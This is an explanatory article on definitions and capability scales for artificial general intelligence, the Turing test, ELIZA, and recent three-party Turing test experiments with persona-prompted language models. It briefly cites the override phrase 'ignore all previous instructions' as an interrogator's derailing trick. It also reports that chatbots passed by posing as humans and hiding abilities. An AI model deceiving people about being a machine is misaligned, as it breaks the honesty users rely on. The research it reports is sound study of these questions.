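# The lowest levels of AI capability scales, and whether chatbots are a milestone toward artificial general intelligence

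## What a capability level is and what "milestone" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreement on which tasks or which people. Several organisations, including the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the intergovernmental OECD, have drawn up scales of capability levels, which are named or numbered steps from simple programs up to AGI or beyond. Chatbots rank quite differently on these scales, so whether they are a milestone toward AGI depends on the scale and on what "milestone" means.

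### Three definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the current wave of AI. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* to ask what would happen to the balance of power if machines could run an arms industry without people. Gubrud defines AGI as AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition does not require consciousness. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle.

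According to an IBM explainer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI with a 2007 book, at the suggestion of the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the common definition, AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Legg has since offered a tighter wording, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes this wording and objects that it quietly shifts the standard set by an earlier definition.

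OpenAI wrote the third definition into its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A system that drafts contracts and proves theorems but cannot control any machine in the physical world could satisfy Legg's definition. It fails Gubrud's test because it cannot fly the aeroplane. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much paid work is physical and on what "most" means. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the charter leaves that word vague. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. *AI Must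 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the "cognitive" wording because a definition that leaves out walking is hardly general.

The definitions also differ on what human standard a machine should meet. Gubrud compares the machine with a brain, partly on speed, which describes hardware more than anyone's work. OpenAI's charter mentions "humans" without specifying which ones. Legg uses "typical" for one standard but also has a higher one. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people perform, and "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

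Differences in wording can matter far more than that. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. Observing what a system does doesn't settle such disputes either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

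### How a level scheme works

A definition of AGI sets a single threshold. Goertzel once proposed one that MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the robot college student test, which a robot passes if it enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. A robot that drops out in the first week gets the same result as one that drops out in the final year, and capability levels are meant to distinguish such cases.

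Most AI capability scales are based on performance and generality. *Performance* is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can do to a given standard. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess extraordinarily well but could do almost nothing else. A bright ten-year-old can do a wide range of tasks, but few of them exceptionally well.

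A scheme then needs an order for its steps and a threshold for each one, so that two assessors looking at the same system reach the same answer. Google DeepMind's levels, for instance, set most of their thresholds at percentiles of skilled adults (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*).

Percentiles depend on the *reference group*, the people with whom the scheme compares the system. Changing this group can move a system several levels even if the system stays the same. A chess program that beats nearly every adult may lose every game against grandmasters. "Human level" is therefore undefined unless the reference group is specified. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the phrase is a social comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and there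 is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities.

Finally, a scheme needs a rule for uneven systems, which is the part most often missing. Suppose a system beats 95 per cent of skilled adults at programming, 60 per cent at summarising documents and 5 per cent at reading a map. If the weakest ability sets the level, the system belongs near the bottom. If the level depends on performance at most tasks, the system is at the 60 per cent mark, above the median. If the best result counts, it is an expert. AI systems are uneven in this way, so their level often depends on which rule the scheme uses.

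### The driving levels

The best-known model for such scales is the set of driving automation levels that SAE International, an association of engineers, issued in January 2014. People have talked of "Level 3" and "Level 4" cars ever since. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), splits driving into separate jobs and specifies who does each.

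| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Backup when the system fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human on standby | Limited |
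| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled driver could go |

Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, is Level 1. A feature that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic but may ask a person to take over is Level 3.

The thresholds are clear, but SAE International calls the level numbers "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are labels and Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A higher level means that the machine takes over a larger share of the driving, not necessarily that it is more capable.

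SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what the feature is designed to do. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it cannot handle. The standard avoids the problem of uneven systems by grading individual features rather than whole vehicles. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

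Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, credit SAE International's driving levels as an inspiration for their five-stage roadmap toward all-purpose robots, and pair the stages with driving analogies. But a roadmap to AGI claims that systems at higher stages are more capable. It therefore needs the ranking that SAE International rejected for its own levels, and the tests that SAE International judged impossible for cars.

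Even a sound ranking does not show how far apart its levels are. In the driving table, moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the car one more control, while moving from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the human backup, and there is no common unit for comparing these changes. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Likewise, reaching the third of five levels does not mean a system is three-fifths of the way to AGI, and the time taken to reach one level is a poor guide to how long the next will take.

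### How a chatbot is made from a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The numbers start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token in passages from an enormous store of text, and after each prediction a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent.

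Training a network to continue text, over trillions of tokens, teaches it a good deal besides grammar. It can continue a half-finished proof or recipe better if it has learned some mathematics and some cooking.

Software produces text by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the passage and running the network again. At this stage the model does little more than continue documents. If given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because exam papers list one question after another.

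Developers then train it further to hold a conversation. They train it on sample dialogues with good replies, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. They also ask people which of two replies is better and adjust the network to favour the preferred kind, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ordinary software around the model keeps the transcript, adds the developer's standing instructions, and sends the whole text through the network each time the user writes. The network's numbers stay fixed during the chat, so when a chatbot refers to an earlier remark, the remark is usually still in the transcript.

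A chatbot, or conversational system, is one way of packaging an LLM. If developers connect the same model to a code editor and a web browser and let it run for hours, it becomes an agent that does work. A scheme that assigns a level to "chatbots" may be rating the model or only the packaging, and the two can belong at very different levels.

### Three senses of "milestone"

People call an achievement a milestone toward AGI for different reasons, which call for different evidence.

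One reason to call an achievement a milestone is that the goal requires it. Nobody becomes a pilot without learning to land, so a first good landing is a milestone in a pilot's training. This kind of milestone is a *required ability*. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues in this way that the path to AGI passes through adaptivity, whichever definition of AGI is adopted. We can test such a claim by reading the definition of the goal. None of the three definitions above mentions conversation, although it is hard to see how a system could do virtually all human cognitive tasks without it.

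A system can also be a milestone as an *ancestor*, when later, more general systems are built from it, much as a finished novel grows out of a first draft even if no sentence survives. The evidence for this is historical, and for AGI some of it doesn't exist yet. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some researchers expect a few more years of larger LLMs to be enough, while others think AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. If the second group is right, LLMs might not be ancestors of AGI. Being useful to later research is a weaker relation. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson points out in Scientific American that narrow projects such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence, but many projects do that without having direct descendants.

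An event is a milestone as *forecasting evidence* when it should change estimates of when AGI will arrive. It need not be a part of AGI or something AGI will be built from, just as a removal van outside a neighbour's house is evidence that the neighbour will leave soon but is no part of the new home. How much estimates should change depends on how much more likely the event is if AGI is near than if it is far off. Someone who gives a one-in-four chance to AGI within ten years, and then sees an event twice as likely if AGI is that near as if it is not, should move from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 2 to 3, or from 25 to 40 per cent. An event equally likely in both cases should not change anyone's estimate, however impressive it looks. Sarma and colleagues think that AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own would force a revision of the assumptions behind forecasts of later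 dates.

Deep Blue's victory was a milestone in one of these senses but hardly in the others. Chess is a cognitive task that people can do, so an AGI in Legg's sense would have to play it at least passably, and Deep Blue had that ability. But it worked by searching vast numbers of chess positions, and no chatbot descends from it. Its victory was also weak evidence for forecasting AGI, because a machine could win at chess by a method that carried over to almost nothing else. According to Mitchell, frustration with projects of this kind made the term AGI popular among researchers.

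## The Turing test: conversation as evidence of general intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence relies on conversation because a conversation can turn to any subject, whereas a chess program needs to know only about chess. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he quickly replaced the question with a game.

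### The imitation game

Turing's game has three players, who communicate by typed messages. In the first version, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part. Most later researchers use a simpler version, now called the Turing test. The interrogator questions a person and a machine, who both try to seem human, and decides which one is the person.

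In the Turing test, the judge communicates with the machine by typing, so its voice and appearance are hidden. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to "shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Definitions of AGI that count only "cognitive" tasks similarly exclude physical abilities.

Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The sample dialogue in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* covers three of them. The interrogator asks for a poem, and the witness declines, claiming to have no talent for it. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after thirty seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Finally, the interrogator describes a chess endgame, and the witness finds the move that gives checkmate. An engineer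 could build a machine for any one of these tasks, but not a separate machine for every question that might come next. So a machine that can handle this sort of questioning probably has abilities that carry over from one subject to another. In the terms of capability scales, the test requires high generality but only modest performance.

Follow-up questions make it harder to pass with memorised answers. Turing compares the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In one imagined exchange, an examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it chose "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

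How much the test reveals about general intelligence depends on what the interrogator asks. If the questions are only about the weather, a machine that can chat about the weather will pass. Turing predicted only that, within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People have often treated the implied 30 per cent rate of deception as the pass mark, though Turing meant it as a prediction. Recent experimenters use 50 per cent, the rate expected if the interrogator guessed at random.

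Turing did not present the game as a test for AGI, a term that came decades later. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the 1950 paper barely uses the word "intelligence" after its title. Later readers made the step from conversation to general intelligence, building on Turing's remark about the fields of human endeavour.

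### ELIZA

The first chatbot showed that a simple program can impress an interrogator who is not trying to catch it out. Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that replied to typed sentences by rule. It looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it took whatever stood between "you" and "me" and inserted it into "What makes you think I ... you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works equally well on a nonsense verb, because no part of the program deals with what "hate" means. When it found no keyword, the program produced a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

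Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and this role did much to make the program seem to understand its users. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about the program, which did not understand what they said.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes how readily users confided in ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot. His secretary objected to the invasion of her privacy when she learned that he could read the conversations. Weizenbaum had hoped that explaining ELIZA's rules plainly would dispel the illusion that it understood people. He wanted his paper to make readers reconsider the program, and wrote that "few programs ever needed it more." Researchers now call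 the tendency to attribute a mind to simple programs the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA weakens any argument that a chatbot has general ability simply because people took it for a person. Experimenters can also use ELIZA as a control. If interrogators cannot tell it from a human, the problem is with the interrogators or the set-up, and a better chatbot's success in the same test means little.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

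Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, have run the most careful recent tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier one, in which each participant talked to a single partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. In this two-party format, a trusting participant can call every partner human. In a three-party test, the interrogator must choose between a person and a machine, and in earlier tests of this kind on older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

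Jones and Bergen (2026) used the harder format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released a first version in March 2025, and PNAS published the full paper in May 2026. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not change them unnoticed to fit the results.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of about 21, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with an average age of 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one for the person and one for the machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters to each. Software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not give it away. After five minutes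 at most, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

The machines were GPT-4.5, then a leading OpenAI model, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an LLM that Meta lets anyone download, with GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and ELIZA for comparison. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played in two versions. Both versions were told that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and both received details of the game and some recent news. One version also received a *persona prompt*, which told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

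A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 five-minute games and later added a fifteen-minute version.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
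| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human, allowing for statistical error. When there are few games, a machine can therefore pass despite winning less than half of them. LLaMa won 45 per cent of its 108 games against undergraduates, with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, so its true rate could have been below 40 per cent. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42 per cent of 76 games on Prolific, which also counts as level with chance under this rule. GPT-4.5 with the persona did not need the allowance for error, because its win rate was well above 50 per cent in both groups. The interrogators were able to identify a weak machine,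 since they picked out the human against ELIZA about three times in four.

A win rate of 73 per cent is odd because interrogators who could not tell the two witnesses apart would have chosen GPT-4.5 only half the time. They noticed a difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human, so reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the human in 73 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and that one of two real people would probably win more often as well. On their account, the win rate measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and avoids their idea of an AI.

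The bottom of the table supports this. GPT-4o and ELIZA had nearly the same win rate, although GPT-4o can explain a proof, write a program and translate a contract, while ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. A test that scores these two systems about equally does not measure general ability, and researchers at Google DeepMind reject it as a measure of AGI because it mostly shows how easily a machine can fool people. Bergen, too, now says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

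### What the persona prompt changes

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen chose it through a preliminary study, in which they tried five prompts on seven models and kept the prompt and the two models that did best. The 73 per cent figure therefore shows what a strong model could do with a well-chosen prompt, but shows little about what a user would encounter when opening a chatbot.

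Jones and Bergen argue that prompting an LLM to adopt a human persona does not invalidate its Turing test result. Every AI system runs on instructions that somebody wrote, and an LLM with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model, making the prompt unnecessary.

This is a good defence of the claim that LLMs can hold a humanlike conversation, but a weaker defence of the claim that they pass by general ability, because part of the task is working out how an ordinary person would behave in this game. The human witnesses did this without a script, while the models had the rules, the goal and the background facts but still needed somebody to tell them what kind of character would be convincing. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may lack "the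 ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

The persona also makes the game easier. A shy young person who types in slang can give short answers, dodge questions and know little about most things without arousing suspicion. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted nineteen-year-old. They don't accept that style explains everything, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. But style evidently mattered a lot, since interrogators cited a witness's language as a reason for their verdict in 27 per cent of games, often mentioning details such as typos.

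Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something they thought an AI would know. Turing foresaw something like this and suggested that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A chatbot therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass, and a system that could do every cognitive task would fail if it would not lie about being a machine. Of the three senses of "milestone", passing the Turing test does not fit the one about required abilities very well, because AGI has to be able to converse but doesn't have to impersonate anyone.

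### Short chats and easy questions

The median conversation in the five-minute games contained eight messages, so an interrogator typically sent each witness about four. That is very little room for the wide-ranging questioning on which Turing's argument depends, and most interrogators did not use it for that. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing imagined. (The categories overlap, since an interrogator could do several of these things in one game.)

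Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but they rarely did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly. An LLM is trained on many descriptions of falling in love, so it can describe that as well as most people can.

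Jones and Bergen ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific to find out whether more time would help interrogators. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Interrogators still could not reliably identify either modern model with three times as long, which rules out the simplest version of the objection that five minutes is too short.

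The length of the game may still make a difference. LLaMa is the only modern model tested in both versions with the same sort of participants, and its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent. Chance could account for a drop of that size, but within the five-minute study, interrogators were also more accurate against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this isn't evidence about the effect of time, because both the model and the time limit changed.

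Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, to future work. They found no sign that people who knew more about LLMs, or used chatbots more often, were better at the game. But an expert who knew which tricks derail a chatbot could start with them, and with an hour to spare could check earlier answers against later ones. Ordinary participants might learn to do the same with practice and feedback. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that some LLMs, with coaching, can pass for human in a short chat with a stranger who is not a specialist. That is remarkable after so many failed attempts, but it is much less than answering questions convincingly on almost any field of human endeavour.

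### Three tiers of evidence

A case for general intelligence needs more than the imitation game, and four other scholars at UC San Diego have tried to make one. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They start by defining it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which is close to Shane Legg's definition. They add that it does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no individual person has, or a humanlike way of working, since there may be other kinds of mind. They also say it does not require superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of any human.

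They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in a summary for the University of California:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

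Chen and colleagues claim that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the superhuman tier, because a standard that nearly all humans fail cannot define human-level intelligence.

The name of the lowest tier is a little misleading. "Adequate conversation" is much easier than convincing an interrogator that the machine, rather than the person, is the human. GPT-4.5 could converse adequately without its persona prompt, but it still lost most of its games. The tier is also closer than the Turing test to what AGI requires, because it doesn't involve deception.

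The argument from these tiers is an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it has rained. People infer a colleague's general intelligence from how they talk and solve problems, without examining their brain, because general intelligence best explains the behaviour. Chen and colleagues think LLMs now provide the same kind of evidence, and more of it than anyone demands from a person. They argue that refusing to draw the same conclusion about LLMs is a double standard.

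There is a good reason for a double standard, however. Abilities tend to come together in people, but less so in AI systems. Somebody who solves PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly also follow a recipe and point to a dog's ear, so a few of a person's abilities are good evidence of the rest. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several LLMs for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, putting "ear" beside a foot, for example. Another contributor replied that this was an engineering problem and would probably go away within a few years. That may be so, but the example shows why olympiad medals are weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. Those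 other abilities therefore need to be tested directly. Expert results in many fields are still some evidence of general intelligence, and much stronger evidence than a five-minute chat.

### Autonomy, bodies and errors

Chen and colleagues answer many objections, including that LLMs do not set their own goals. They accept that even AI agents usually wait for someone to give them a task, but compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi and argue that a source that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, writing on Daily Nous, would press a student who gave this reply in an essay for much more argument. Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting one's behaviour to pursue them.

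Who is right here depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to do cognitive tasks, an oracle could have it, provided that carrying out a long project counts as a series of questions and answers. But OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous systems", which excludes an oracle that only responds to questions. Chen and colleagues' answer is reasonable for their own definition, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's.

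Critics also say that general intelligence requires a body that can act in the world, and Chen and colleagues have more difficulty answering this objection. They respond that people would call an alien they knew only by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They say that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition of AGI is based on what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is among the core cognitive abilities, the alien may be intelligent without meeting that definition.

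Chen and colleagues could reply that movement is not a cognitive task. That would restore consistency, but it would also narrow the meaning of "general", which is what critics of the "cognitive" wording objected to. The Hawking example doesn't help much either, because Hawking learned about the world with a working body for two decades before illness took away most of his movement. His case shows that a mind can keep its intelligence without much movement, but it doesn't show whether a mind could acquire that intelligence without a body.

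Critics of Chen and colleagues have the best evidence for their objection about errors. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, stating falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that humans also have false memories and biases, and often assert them just as confidently. This is true, and it shows that a system can make things up and still be generally intelligent. But people can often tell roughly where their knowledge ends. One contributor to Daily Nous suggests asking a philosophy professor which of their answers are unreliable and comparing the reply with the professor's actual mistakes. The contributor expects the two to match better than they would for an LLM.

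Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment that points the same way. People and LLMs rated the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions and often gave the same ratings. When the evidence was mixed or thin, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to give a confident rating even if the material included warnings about the uncertainty. Knowing when one might be wrong is part of *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Metacognition is itself a cognitive ability, so a weakness in it counts against a system under the definition that Chen and colleagues use. But that definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks, so one weakness doesn't settle whether a system qualifies.

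### Does it matter how the machine does it?

In their longer essay and in a letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue more broadly that Chen and colleagues have confused high scores with the flexible, reliable competence that "AGI" originally meant. They add that tests are easy to game, citing Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled a third of the judges at a 2014 event by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its odd English and gaps in knowledge seem natural.

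Goostman is a fair warning about the imitation game, and GPT-4.5's slangy persona is somewhat similar. The example is weaker evidence against the expert tier. A character with excuses for ignorance can get through five minutes of chat, but it cannot win an olympiad medal, which requires correct proofs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to worry that developers can train a model on problems that resemble the test. They also play down the models' solutions to open mathematical problems, describing them as searches through known techniques or as answers to questions that few people had tried. That argument has become much less convincing, since AI systems solved several famous problems later in 2026. Their points about reliability and about long projects that need human help have to be supported by other evidence.

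Similar behaviour can come from different processes, which makes it hard to infer intelligence from behaviour. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds succeeded even with pictures they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons reason about people as humans do. For the same reason, the Tech Policy Press essay *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* recommends saying that an LLM that passes the bar exam "behaves as if it knows the law".

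The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an extreme version of this idea on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that pairs every possible conversation, up to any point, with a sensible next reply. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but Maudlin says nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't consist only in giving good answers.

This is convincing as a point about definitions but not as an account of real chatbots. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^300, or 10^90, sensible messages of 300 characters. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A table with an entry for every such message could not exist, let alone a table for whole conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B has only 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it must produce most of its replies by some method that applies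 to many cases at once. Maudlin answers that size was never the point, and that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with good output can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Maudlin has a better argument, based on background knowledge. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been stocking the shop with skilful imitations. Maudlin says it is likewise reasonable to demand more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text than from a person. In 1950 it was hard to see how a machine could converse well on any subject without general ability. Training on a vast store of human writing is now another possible explanation, so fluent conversation is weaker evidence than Turing could have expected. It is still evidence, but more weight should now go to tasks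 where imitating existing text is not enough, such as solving new problems, noticing one's own errors and finishing long pieces of work.

The February 2026 blog post *Turing cycles* objects more to the question than to the answer. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence and science-fiction robots. This is a minor fault, since Chen and colleagues explicitly separate AGI from superintelligence. More importantly, the post argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another.

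If that is right, the problem starts with the tiers, which rank conversation, expert problem-solving and discovery by how difficult people usually find them. A machine may acquire these abilities in a different order, and could win a mathematics medal before it can reliably identify which of its answers are guesses.

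## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: chatbots as "Emerging AGI"

Chen and colleagues rank abilities on a single scale, but researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed grading performance and generality separately. In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and its rivals the lowest AI grade for general systems, "Emerging AGI". Shane Legg is one of the paper's eight authors. Under this scheme chatbots are a first step towards AGI almost by definition, so the criteria for the grade matter.

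### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine ways of defining AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works, so an AGI need not think like a person or be conscious. It should consider both generality and performance. The tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive, but not physical. A system should qualify once it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it, because legal or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a standard test. Finally, a definition should describe stages on the way to AGI, much as the levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

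Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that LLMs were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that AGI requires performance as well as generality, and that a model that writes code and does mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough.

### The grid

The scheme has six levels of performance and two categories of generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

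| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
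| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (would be artificial superintelligence) |

A later revision of the paper renamed Level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso". A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 out of 100 people who have the skill. Each level sets a minimum performance for most tasks, so a Competent AGI might be superhuman at a few of them.

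The general examples at Level 1 are all LLMs or chatbots built on them. Bard was Google's first competitor to ChatGPT, Gemini is the family of models that replaced it, and Llama 2 is a predecessor of the Meta model in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading models were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. The models were only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy, so that was their overall level. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish this mixture of levels with each model, which would give users much more information than a single overall level.

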